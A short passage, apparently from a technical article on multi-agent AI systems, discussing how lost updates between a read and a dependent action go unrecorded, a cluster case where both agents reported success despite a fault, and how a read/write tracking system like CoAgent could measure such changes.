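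Published cases are also a biased sample, because major outages are investigated but lost updates that nobody notices are never recorded. In the cluster case, both agents reported success, and the researchers found the fault only by comparing the results with serial runs. A company whose agents already use a system that tracks reads and writes, such as CoAgent, could count how often data changes between a read and the action that depends on it. It would have to count these changes in successful runs as well as failed ones, then check how many caused harm.
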